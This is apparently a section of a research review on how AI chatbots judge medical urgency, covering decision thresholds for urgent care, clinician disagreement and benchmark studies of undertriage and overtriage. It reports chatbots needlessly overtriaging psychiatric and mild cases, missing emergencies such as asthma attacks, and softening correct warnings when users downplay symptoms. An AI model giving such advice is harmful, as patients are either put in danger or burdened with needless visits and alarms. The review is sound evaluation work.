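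In a second study, the researchers replaced the neutral sentence with an unpleasant but non-threatening one, such as a remark about the region's poverty. Participants still favored the author who gave the warning by similar margins, so a gloomy tone does not explain the effect.

The effect seems to depend on comparison. When participants read one description at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7, the first description they read scored about the same with the warning (5.4) as without it (5.5). The version with the warning scored about half a point higher when it came second, after a version without one. The version without the warning seemed to score lower when it came second, perhaps because readers now knew what it had left out. Preference data come from comparisons, so this effect should appear in them. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a single calm answer about a headache may not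 notice that it left out the possibility of a bleed.

Seeming competent doesn't guarantee a better overall rating. When Boyer and Parren asked which author was more pleasant as a person, participants tended not to choose the one who gave the warning. A rater choosing the "better" reply has to weigh competence against pleasantness, and the product studies don't show which would matter more. The cancer patients in Houston rated the more optimistic doctor as both more capable and more compassionate, but the franker doctor gave the patient nothing to act on, unlike someone who warns about leeches.

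The experiments also varied whether an author mentioned a danger, which is different from recommending urgent care. The calm headache reply could mention the same danger through safety-netting, such as telling the woman to go to hospital at once if her neck becomes stiff. That reply would still be wrong because her neck is already stiff, but a rater who missed that detail might think it was as competent as the hospital reply. A fair test of urgency therefore has to compare replies that name the same dangers and have the same tone.

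### Believing a warning

People may also believe warnings more readily than claims about benefits. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue that natural selection produced this bias because ignoring a true warning tends to do more harm than believing a false one. For example, someone who ignores a true warning about a poisonous plant may die, while someone who believes a false one only goes without the plant. Claims about benefits have no such regular imbalance, because missing a real opportunity may do more or less harm than chasing a false one.

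To test this, they took ten facts and wrote two equally true versions of each, one describing a hazard and the other a benefit. They told participants that the statements came from the news, and 202 US volunteers rated from 1 to 7 how likely each one was to be true. Statements about hazards scored 4.74 on average and statements about benefits 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Those who saw the world as dangerous showed a slightly larger gap, though the link was very weak.

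The calm headache reply says that a danger is unlikely, which is not quite a benefit in this sense. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier research closer to this case, in which people more readily believed reports that a product was dangerous than reports that it was safe.

A gap of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is modest, and it measures belief rather than liking. The parents of premature babies mostly preferred the hopeful wording of the same odds, and people may prefer it even if they find the gloomier wording easier to believe. The effect on ratings may therefore depend on the instructions. Raters' readiness to believe warnings should favour the urgent reply if a company asks which reply is more accurate, but it may make little difference if the company asks which they would rather receive.

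### Blame for a missed emergency

Raters might also favour urgent advice because they can imagine being blamed, or blaming someone else, for a missed emergency. If the woman stays at home and dies of a bleed, her family will ask who told her to wait. If she spends the night in hospital with a migraine, she may be annoyed, but few people would call the advice reckless.

This is a reasonable guess, but no experiment seems to have tested it on symptom advice. The nearest research concerns screening, where a healthy person may get an alarming result and a sick person a reassuring one. *Designing Information Materials to Reduce Blame and Build Trust in Health Screening* links inaccurate results in general to frustration, blame and loss of trust, so needless alarms may provoke these reactions too. People also tend to assign blame once they know the outcome, whereas a rater reading a calm reply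 would have to imagine a bad one.

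## What makes advice to seek urgent care appropriate

Anyone advising the woman with the headache doesn't know whether she has a bleed or a migraine and can only estimate the chance of each. The right advice depends on those chances and on how bad it would be to reassure her if she has a bleed or to send her to urgent care if she has a migraine.

### The threshold for sending someone

Call the chance of an emergency p, the cost of a needless urgent visit C_o and the cost of a missed emergency C_u. If everyone with the same symptoms goes to hospital, the average cost of error is (1 − p) × C_o, because only the people without an emergency go needlessly. If everyone stays at home, it is p × C_u. Sending people is the better policy when p × C_u is larger than (1 − p) × C_o, which rearranges to

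p > p* = C_o / (C_o + C_u)

The approach comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which worked out when a doctor should treat, test or do neither. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treatment as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a person who has the disease and H is the harm of treating a person who does not. Replacing B with C_u and H with C_o gives the formula above.

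If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless visit, advice to seek urgent care is appropriate when the probability of an emergency is above p* = 1/50, or 2%. If it is 99 times as bad, p* is 1%.

Among 1,000 people whose symptoms carry a 3% risk of an emergency, 30 have one and 970 do not. Sending them all to hospital causes 970 units of harm, one for each needless visit. Keeping them all at home causes 30 × 49 = 1,470 units, or 2,970 at the higher ratio. The correct advice is therefore to send all 1,000, even though 970 of the visits will be needless. An answer is alarmist if it urges urgent care when the chance of an emergency, on the information available, is below the threshold. A needless visit does not make the answer alarmist, though the person could later complain that the chatbot overreacted. By the same standard, advice to stay at home can be right even for the rare person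 who turns out to be in danger.

At a risk of 1.5%, staying at home is the better choice under the first ratio and seeking urgent care is better under the second, so two careful people who agree on the medical facts can still give opposite advice if they use different ratios.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to chatbots. In their example, a ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9%. They argue that no ratio is correct for everyone, since staff in a crowded emergency department, staff in a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably weigh the errors differently.

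A chatbot's advice implies some ratio even if nobody chose one. To estimate it, Yamin and colleagues asked each model how likely an emergency was, asked separately what the patient should do, and found the ratio that best explained the recommendations. The ratio varied between models and with how much reasoning a given model did. Most models' stated probabilities did not match how often emergencies occurred in the test cases. A model that seems to advise urgent care once the chance of an emergency reaches 9% may therefore be doing so at a quite different real risk.

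### What the two costs include

The harm from missing an emergency is the death, disability or longer illness that prompt care would have prevented. A growing mole may be a deadly cancer, but one night's delay makes little difference, so its reference level is an appointment within weeks. An asthma attack is usually less deadly than melanoma, but the serious harm may come within the next few hours.

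A needless visit takes time and money and often means a frightening night. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) lists crowded emergency departments, cascades of further tests and alarm fatigue among the harms of overtriage. Someone whom a chatbot has sent to hospital three times for nothing may ignore the fourth warning, even if that one is a real emergency. Still, the paper treats missing a brain bleed as orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan, which implies that a scan is justified when the chance of a bleed is about 1%, or even lower.

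The woman with the headache bears the fear, the bill and the danger, while other patients bear most of the crowding, so an adviser who thinks only of her will use a lower threshold than a health service that counts everyone. Her threshold also depends on her own values, which Djulbegovic and colleagues include by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. If she dreads hospitals so much that a needless visit counts double, a ratio of 1 to 49 becomes 2 to 49 and her threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. Her sudden headache and stiff neck probably put her risk well above either figure.

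Real advice usually has more than two levels. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested language models on 200 synthetic cases of feverish illness, based on patient records from 19 Nigerian primary health centres. They chose these costs to reflect conditions in such clinics:

| What the patient needs | Cost of treating at the clinic | Cost of referring today | Cost of referring now |
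|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the clinic | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose a patient either has an emergency or can safely stay at the clinic. Given the values in the table, the best choice is treatment at the clinic if the chance of an emergency is below about 8%, referral today if it is between 8% and 20%, and immediate referral if it is higher. In the middle range, the best advice will always look wrong afterwards, because referral today is too slow for a patient with an emergency and unnecessary for one without.

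Gabriel and Olawuyi also tried penalties for a system with plenty of hospital places, in which treating an emergency at the clinic carried a penalty of 50. A rule of referring everyone immediately then had a lower average penalty than any of the three language models they tested, partly because half the test cases were emergencies. A poor choice of penalties can make a dangerous model look like the best one. When they assumed that hospitals were nearly full and heavily penalized needless immediate referrals, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, performed best, although it had advised care the same day rather than immediately for 77 of the 100 emergencies.

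### How clinicians set a reference level

Clinicians who set a reference level rarely calculate a threshold. Their choice combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about costs.

The usual measure of agreement between clinicians is kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. The three physicians who set the levels for Ramaswamy and colleagues reached 0.90, after one of the researchers gathered the relevant guidelines for each scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians reviewed 657 cases without knowing the outcomes, using only what staff knew when the patient arrived. They disagreed on 23.6% of cases (kappa 0.72) and settled those by discussion and majority vote.

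Agreement can be much lower. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reports a kappa of only 0.22 between two ophthalmologists judging the urgency of eye complaints. The paper suggests that narrow urgency categories may be part of the reason, since a tool tested at the University of Pennsylvania with three wide categories reached 0.91 against its reference standard. It is easier to agree that an eye problem needs attention within a month than to agree on which day it should be seen.

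Clinicians may also disagree because they estimate the risk differently, or agree on the risk but weigh the errors differently. A kappa score cannot distinguish these explanations. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014), 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, decided whether to treat patients in written cases about lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose treatment as its benefits shrank relative to its harms, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than one based on harms and probabilities alone. A doctor who would regret a missed clot more than needless treatment may treat at a lower risk than the published figures justify.

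Doctors on a panel may agree with each other but still disagree with other doctors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a physician re-examine 15 chatbot answers to the cases from Ramaswamy and colleagues. The physician's preferred triage level fell within the accepted range for only six. The researchers had selected these 15 because the physician's earlier labels conflicted with the reference level or with both automated judges, so the result exaggerates how often doctors differ. But the physician also rejected the emergency label for an asthma attack case that strongly affects the original study's results.

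Some symptoms fit two levels of urgency. Of the 30 two-level vignettes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, 24 were on the border between seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours and going to an emergency department. In such cases, the risk may be close to the threshold, where the expected downsides of the two options are almost equal, or doctors may reasonably disagree about where the threshold should be. A chatbot can then recommend either level without being alarmist or falsely reassuring.

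When a case fits two neighbouring urgency levels, researchers who need a single label have to choose one. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators picked the more urgent level. This rule is cautious for patients, but it counts a model's answer as undertriage when the model chooses the lower of two defensible levels. Yamin and colleagues left borderline cases out of their main analysis and counted them as emergencies in a second one, which was the main reason emergencies rose from 11% of the test cases to 51%.

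### When a person cannot reach care

Ramaswamy and colleagues added a statement about a barrier to care to half of their prompts but kept the reference level the same. This is reasonable because a lack of transport does not make an illness less dangerous, but it can make a needless visit more burdensome. If a long journey at night makes that burden five times as large, a ratio of 1 to 49 becomes 5 to 49 and the threshold rises from 2% to about 9%. Distance can also make waiting more dangerous, because a person who gets worse at home will still be hours from help. Someone on a remote farm may therefore have reason to stay home with a mild symptom but leave early with one that could worsen quickly.

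A good answer separates how soon someone needs care from how they can get it. If the woman with the headache has no car, she still needs to go to hospital tonight, and the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance. Letting her wait until a friend can drive her the next day would be undertriage. If no hospital is within reach, the chatbot should help her find the best care available, such as a clinician by phone, without suggesting that the delay is safe.

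### When to ask a question first

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot only that her headache began the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life or that it started as she lifted a suitcase. The chatbot does not ask for more detail and recommends routine follow-up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send this message and five of them have a brain bleed. The risk is 0.5%, below a 2% threshold, so a chatbot that had to answer at once would be right to advise them all to stay home. If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed as 49, the five missed bleeds add up to 245 units. Now suppose the chatbot first asks whether the pain reached full strength within seconds, and four of the five people with a bleed and 46 of the others say yes. The risk is 8% among those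 who say yes and about 0.1% among those who say no. Sending only those who say yes to urgent care results in 46 units of harm from needless visits and 49 from the one missed bleed, a total of 95.

Pauker and Kassirer applied the same logic to medical tests, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision. A question costs far less than a scan, so it is worth asking over a wider range of probabilities, but it has little value if no plausible answer would change the advice. The first woman has already reported a sudden headache and a stiff neck, so the chatbot should tell her to go to hospital before asking anything else.

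Sivanathan and colleagues say that doctors lower the threshold for investigation when a history is sparse. Under the formula, though, missing information doesn't change the threshold unless it changes the costs. The doctor should instead avoid treating a danger as ruled out just because the patient hasn't mentioned it. In a test that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, language models seldom allowed for missing information in this way. When the models were given a fifth of the history instead of all of it, the share of cases in which a model identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Prompting a model to gather more history doesn't always help, though, and in other work they cite it lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

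Hua and colleagues have a label for cases where the chatbot should ask for more information first. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) instead used only messages that contained all the facts needed to assign a triage level.

When chatbots can answer freely, they often combine questions with conditional advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected 720 such answers from six models. In a keyword search, 60% appeared to make escalation depend on something the user had to check or report, and 37% appeared to ask a direct question. A typical answer told the user to go to the emergency department if their blood glucose was above a stated level. Such a condition is in effect a question that users have to answer alone, which works if they have a glucose meter. People without one also need to know what to do, and some answers told anyone who couldn't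 check to go.

### What safety-netting can and cannot do

Unlike a question about the patient's current condition, safety-netting prepares for what may happen next. According to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, Roger Neighbour introduced the term in this sense in 1987. He proposed that GPs ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

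Such advice has to be conditional. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes "if this happens, do that" advice from an ordinary follow-up appointment, which the patient attends whatever happens. *Patients' and clinicians' views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice* lists what the patient needs to hear: that the diagnosis is uncertain, how the illness should develop, what to watch for, and when and how to get help. "See a doctor if you're worried" leaves out most of this. For a sore throat, a chatbot might say that it is probably a virus but could be something else, that it should improve within a week, and that the patient should go to hospital at once if they have trouble breathing or swallowing fluids.

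Clinicians broadly agree that they should give this advice when a diagnosis is uncertain or carries a known risk of serious complications, according to *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*. But *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* reports that no widely accepted guidelines describe the best form for it.

Good safety-netting can change whether urgent care is the right advice. If it leads people to return in time often enough to halve the average harm from a missed emergency, a ratio of 1 to 49 becomes 1 to 24.5 and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. The 1,000 people with a 3% risk could then reasonably stay at home and watch for changes, provided they would notice the warning signs and the illness would leave them time to act. A child with a fever often gets worse over hours, so a parent who knows what to look for can respond.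 A brain bleed may kill before anyone can act on a new symptom, so even a perfect list of warning signs would not make it safe for the woman with the headache to wait until morning.

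## How often chatbots advise too little or too much urgency

Chatbots sometimes advise too little urgency and sometimes too much. The share of emergencies they rate too low ranges from zero in some tests to more than half in others, and the share of mild cases they rate too high varies almost as much. The results depend on the cases, the model and the answer format researchers asked for, so no single test gives an error rate for chatbots in general.

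The balance between the two errors can also shift while overall accuracy stays about the same, as it did with symptom checkers, the apps and websites that gave triage advice before chatbots did. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 of them in 2020 and compared the results with a 2015 study that had used the same 45 vignettes. Median accuracy was 59% in 2015 and 56% in 2020. But among apps that could recommend self-care, there were 2.8 overtriage errors for every undertriage error in 2015 and only 1.1 in 2020. The later apps sent 3% of self-care cases to an emergency department, down from 18%, but they recognised only 57% of emergencies, down from 79%. Their mix of errors had become more like that of lay people. Only eight apps were in both samples, so part of the shift reflects which products were on the market.

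### ChatGPT Health at the two extremes

Ramaswamy and colleagues put each of their 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health 16 times between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. The service then ran on GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. The 16 versions combined four changes: the patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman, and the message did or did not mention an obstacle to getting care and somebody else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 answers. Half of them concerned vignettes with a single correct level, and the best-known figures come from that half:

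| Reference level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 83, all too urgent |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 9 |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 37 |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 33, all not urgent enough |

The overtriage was mostly mild. None of the 83 answers recommended an emergency department for a home-care problem, and most recommended a scheduled visit to a doctor. The undertriage was more serious, because all 33 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours when the patient had an emergency.

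Those 33 answers, however, cover only two illnesses. The four emergency vignettes describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each written once with symptoms alone and once with test results added. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (about 88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (about 16%). The published average of 52% is far from the rate for either illness, and adding a third illness could have changed it substantially.

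The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health noted that his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It discounted this, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis misses also came from the version with test results. In one answer, ChatGPT Health called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring, although ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition.

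Including test results cut overtriage of the mild, home-care cases from 95% to 34%. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health overtriaged a sore throat in 13 of 16 answers, usually because the patient might need a test for strep, a bacterial infection. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, the chatbot made no errors in 16 answers. People who type their symptoms at home rarely have such results, so the 95% figure is closer to their situation.

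ChatGPT Health did much better with emergencies that most doctors would recognise at once. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), none of its 128 answers advised too little urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The symptoms of the woman with the sudden headache and stiff neck are closer to a classic presentation, so ChatGPT Health might well have told her to go to hospital.

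For the other 480 of the 960 answers, the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. Only three of these answers fell below the lower level. But when a doctor's visit within two days and an immediate trip to the emergency department were both acceptable, ChatGPT Health recommended the less urgent visit 73% of the time.

The opinions of friends and relatives affected only these borderline cases. Some messages included false reassurance, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious, and others included false alarm. The recommendation shifted in 13% of the borderline answers with such an opinion and 3% of those without one. According to the paper's abstract, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 out of 40. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. The experiment is good evidence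 that other people's opinions can change the advice in borderline cases, but weak evidence that relatives who play symptoms down can keep the chatbot from recognising a clear emergency.

The patient's race, sex, and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an important one. For example, the data are compatible with an undertriage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

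The triage levels do not capture one failure, which involves a banner that ChatGPT Health can display with the number of a suicide and crisis line. In two versions of a message, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to the version without test results. It appeared in none of the 16 answers to the version with normal blood test results, although those results have no bearing on whether he needs a crisis line.

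OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. Both points are reasonable, and other researchers have since partly tested both.

### The same cases in four formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues used an exam-style prompt that told the chatbot to rely only on the message, choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first, and state its confidence. To find out how much of the error rate came from these instructions, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. For the patient-style version, a language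 model rewrote each case as an ordinary message without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewritten messages.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
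| Patient-style | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the emergency figure tripled from the first row of the table to the third. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers, and the table shows the average of their scores.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They also used only the basic version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man who does not mention any obstacle to care or anyone else's opinion. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the four emergencies in those versions, so the figure to compare with the table is 25%, not 52%. Its overall accuracy on the 60 basic vignettes was 80%, close to that of the six models.

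Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage was placed in the 24–48 hour category, but few readers would take them as permission to wait two days. For the asthma case with symptoms alone, the advice was to be seen the same day, within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. For ketoacidosis with symptoms alone, the answers named the illness and included advice to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they generally chose the lower level.

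A patient with ketoacidosis who reads and follows all of that advice will go to hospital, but one who stops reading at "get seen today" may spend the afternoon trying to get an appointment. Neither group of researchers tested how patients would read the advice.

The disputed asthma label matters even more. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health undertriaged. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours could be appropriate for the asthma patient. If that is right, the 17% in the first row of the table falls to zero, because all eight misses came from the asthma vignette with symptoms alone. ChatGPT Health's 33 misses would fall to five, all of them ketoacidosis answers. But this is one physician's opinion, based on a small sample of answers, against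 that of three who had the relevant guidelines in front of them. Any error rate that depends mainly on the asthma label is therefore uncertain.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look less safe. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma case and ran each model 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. So forcing a choice caused undertriage in one set of cases and reduced it in the other. Because the models generate a new answer for each format, these experiments cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in scoring.

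Harada (2026) found a more extreme result in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on Japanese vignettes. The model had to fill in separate fields for the main action, its timing and what to do if things got worse. In nearly all of the 1,422 answers to cases with danger signs, the main action was less urgent than the minimum acceptable one. For a sudden severe headache, the main action was usually self-care. Many of these answers did say to act immediately, but in the wrong field. However, Harada prompted the model to behave as a layperson, so the answers may simulate what a patient would do rather than show what the model would advise a patient to do.

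The free-text results matter most for preference data because raters and users read prose. Across all 60 patient-style vignettes, the judging models labelled free-text answers too urgent somewhat more often than not urgent enough (170 labels to 137). When the message contained only symptoms, the two labels were about equally common (94 too urgent, 103 not urgent enough).

### What newer models miss

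Yamin and colleagues found that newer models caught far more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had on the same vignettes. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and recommended an emergency department for about 10% of the other patients, none of them home-care cases. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the emergencies and recommended an emergency department for 12–28% of the other patients.

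The models differed less in how well they recognised danger than in the level of risk at which they advised emergency care. When the researchers asked for the probability of an emergency, every model rated a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency 95–99% of the time. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in needless referrals.

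A strict threshold can't explain all the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught with the same number of false alarms. The 94–100% and the original 48% both come from the same two illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, so the higher figure shows only that newer models handle those cases better.

Another product's results on the same vignettes suggest that missing information also matters. According to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies. It undertriaged 25% of those with symptoms alone and none of those with test results. ChatGPT Health did slightly worse on emergencies when test results were included, although that difference could easily be chance.

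Recent models look worse when tested on a wider range of emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked for a clear, concise answer to a patient and set no format. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, compared the answers with a standard fixed in advance. A third of the questions described emergencies, so the overall rates are higher than they would be for a typical mix of questions.

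| Chatbot | Undertriage, all 150 questions | Undertriage, 50 high-risk questions | Acceptable urgency, 50 high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 62% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100%. The remaining answers cannot be overtriage, so they probably gave no clear recommendation about when to seek care. For a person in an emergency, such an answer may be little better than advice to wait. Xiao and colleagues also asked the same questions again in a new conversation. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of them and Grok 4.1 to 85%.

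Two other studies used records of real emergency department patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two triage tools meant for patients on 10,030 cases. Both tools undertriaged acute neurological complaints more often than other complaints. Triage nurses set the reference level, and they could see the patients and measure their vital signs. Neither tool had that information.

*ELICITED* (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence can warn of a serious miss, meaning a case that the hospital placed in one of the two most urgent of five levels but the model placed in one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors, but lower confidence was not a reliable signal across models. These two are the newest models in any of the tests described here, and both already have successors.

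Everyone in such records had already decided to go to hospital, and the nurses were ranking them for treatment. A low rank does not mean the patient should have stayed at home, so the error rates do not apply directly to advice for someone still deciding whether to go.

### Too much urgency in psychiatric cases

The chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* leaned heavily in the opposite direction. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in March 2026. They used 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency: routine care, and assessment within a week, within 24–48 hours or immediately. They gave the models each vignette in a single long message with all the necessary facts.

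The models advised too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%; 95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 15.9%). Of the 786 errors across all urgency levels, 763 were too urgent. The models advised too much urgency in 54% of the routine cases, 80% of those that needed assessment within a week and 48% of those that needed it within 24–48 hours. About 95% of all errors were off by only one level.

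Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). The models ranked the cases by urgency similarly, so they seem to have differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. The researchers worked out a rule for relabelling each model's answers, such as by moving some down a level, and applied it to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the models caught as many emergencies as before. Some of the overtriage therefore did not make the models safer, at least on these vignettes.

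The reference levels may explain part of the overtriage. GPT-5.4 wrote each vignette to fit a chosen level, and a psychiatrist then checked it. When 50 clinicians rated the cases independently, two clinicians judging the same case agreed only 63% of the time, with less agreement at the middle levels than at the extremes. The pattern remained when the researchers scored the models against the clinicians' ratings instead. By that measure, the models undertriaged 35 of 430 trials (8.1%) in cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians had called emergencies.

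The models reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed, but also in about 96% of all their answers. In those missed cases, they often recognised that the person was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, yet chose assessment within 24–48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. ChatGPT Health had reasoned similarly about the man with asthma who could still speak in full sentences.

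Removing the triage instructions made little difference here. When simply asked for one sentence on what to do next and when, the models caught 96% of emergencies and overtriaged 40% of all cases. Free-text answers had raised measured undertriage in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, perhaps because longer answers can include conditions that don't fit in a single sentence.

Chatbots do not always overtriage psychiatric cases. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports undertriage of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, with overtriage of only 8–11%. The studies differ in patients, models and scoring, any of which could explain the contrast.

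### Recommending before asking

A chatbot can also recommend a level of care before it has enough information to choose one. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models at 269 points in 123 cases, revealing more of the patient's story at each point. At 74 of these points, the right response was to ask for more information. The models did so in only 19% of their answers, or 34% when the prompt asked for a brief, safe and action-oriented answer. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment, which the models did in 35% of these answers without that instruction and 42% with it.

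Advice to make an appointment may be right, more cautious than necessary or dangerously inadequate, depending on details the patient hasn't yet given. Someone who reports only dizziness could have skipped lunch or could be having a stroke. Recommending an appointment may end the conversation before the patient gives those details.

The table gives results for three of the models, with the figure for plain messages first and the figure with the extra instruction second. The last column includes cases where the chatbot recommended care when it should have asked a question.

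| Model | Urgent cases without urgent advice | Other cases with urgent advice | Care recommended unnecessarily or too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16%, 10% | 18%, 17% | 43%, 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20%, 14% | 10%, 8% | 34%, 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 45%, 37% | 3%, 6% | 7%, 15% |

Gemini Pro rarely recommended care needlessly but missed more than a third of the urgent cases, even with the instruction. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases and raised the most false alarms. The instruction was a single sentence in the prompt, and it made all three models more likely to recommend care even though it didn't mention the consequences of missed cases or false alarms.

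The reference levels behind these figures are weaker than those in the ChatGPT Health test. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to turn real consultations and patient messages into staged cases. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that the process flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. The researchers capped answers at 300 tokens (about 225 words), which may have affected about 14% of the answers to plain messages. A wordy model that put its recommendation at the end could therefore have received too low a score.

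### Advice that softens under pushback

A chatbot can give the right advice and then withdraw it. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots. One supports teachers and parents with children's hearing in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens patients for a lung exercise programme in India. The researchers ran versions based on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, Google's medical model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the patients in conversations of up to ten exchanges, and its instructions included downplaying symptoms after the chatbot had raised an alarm.

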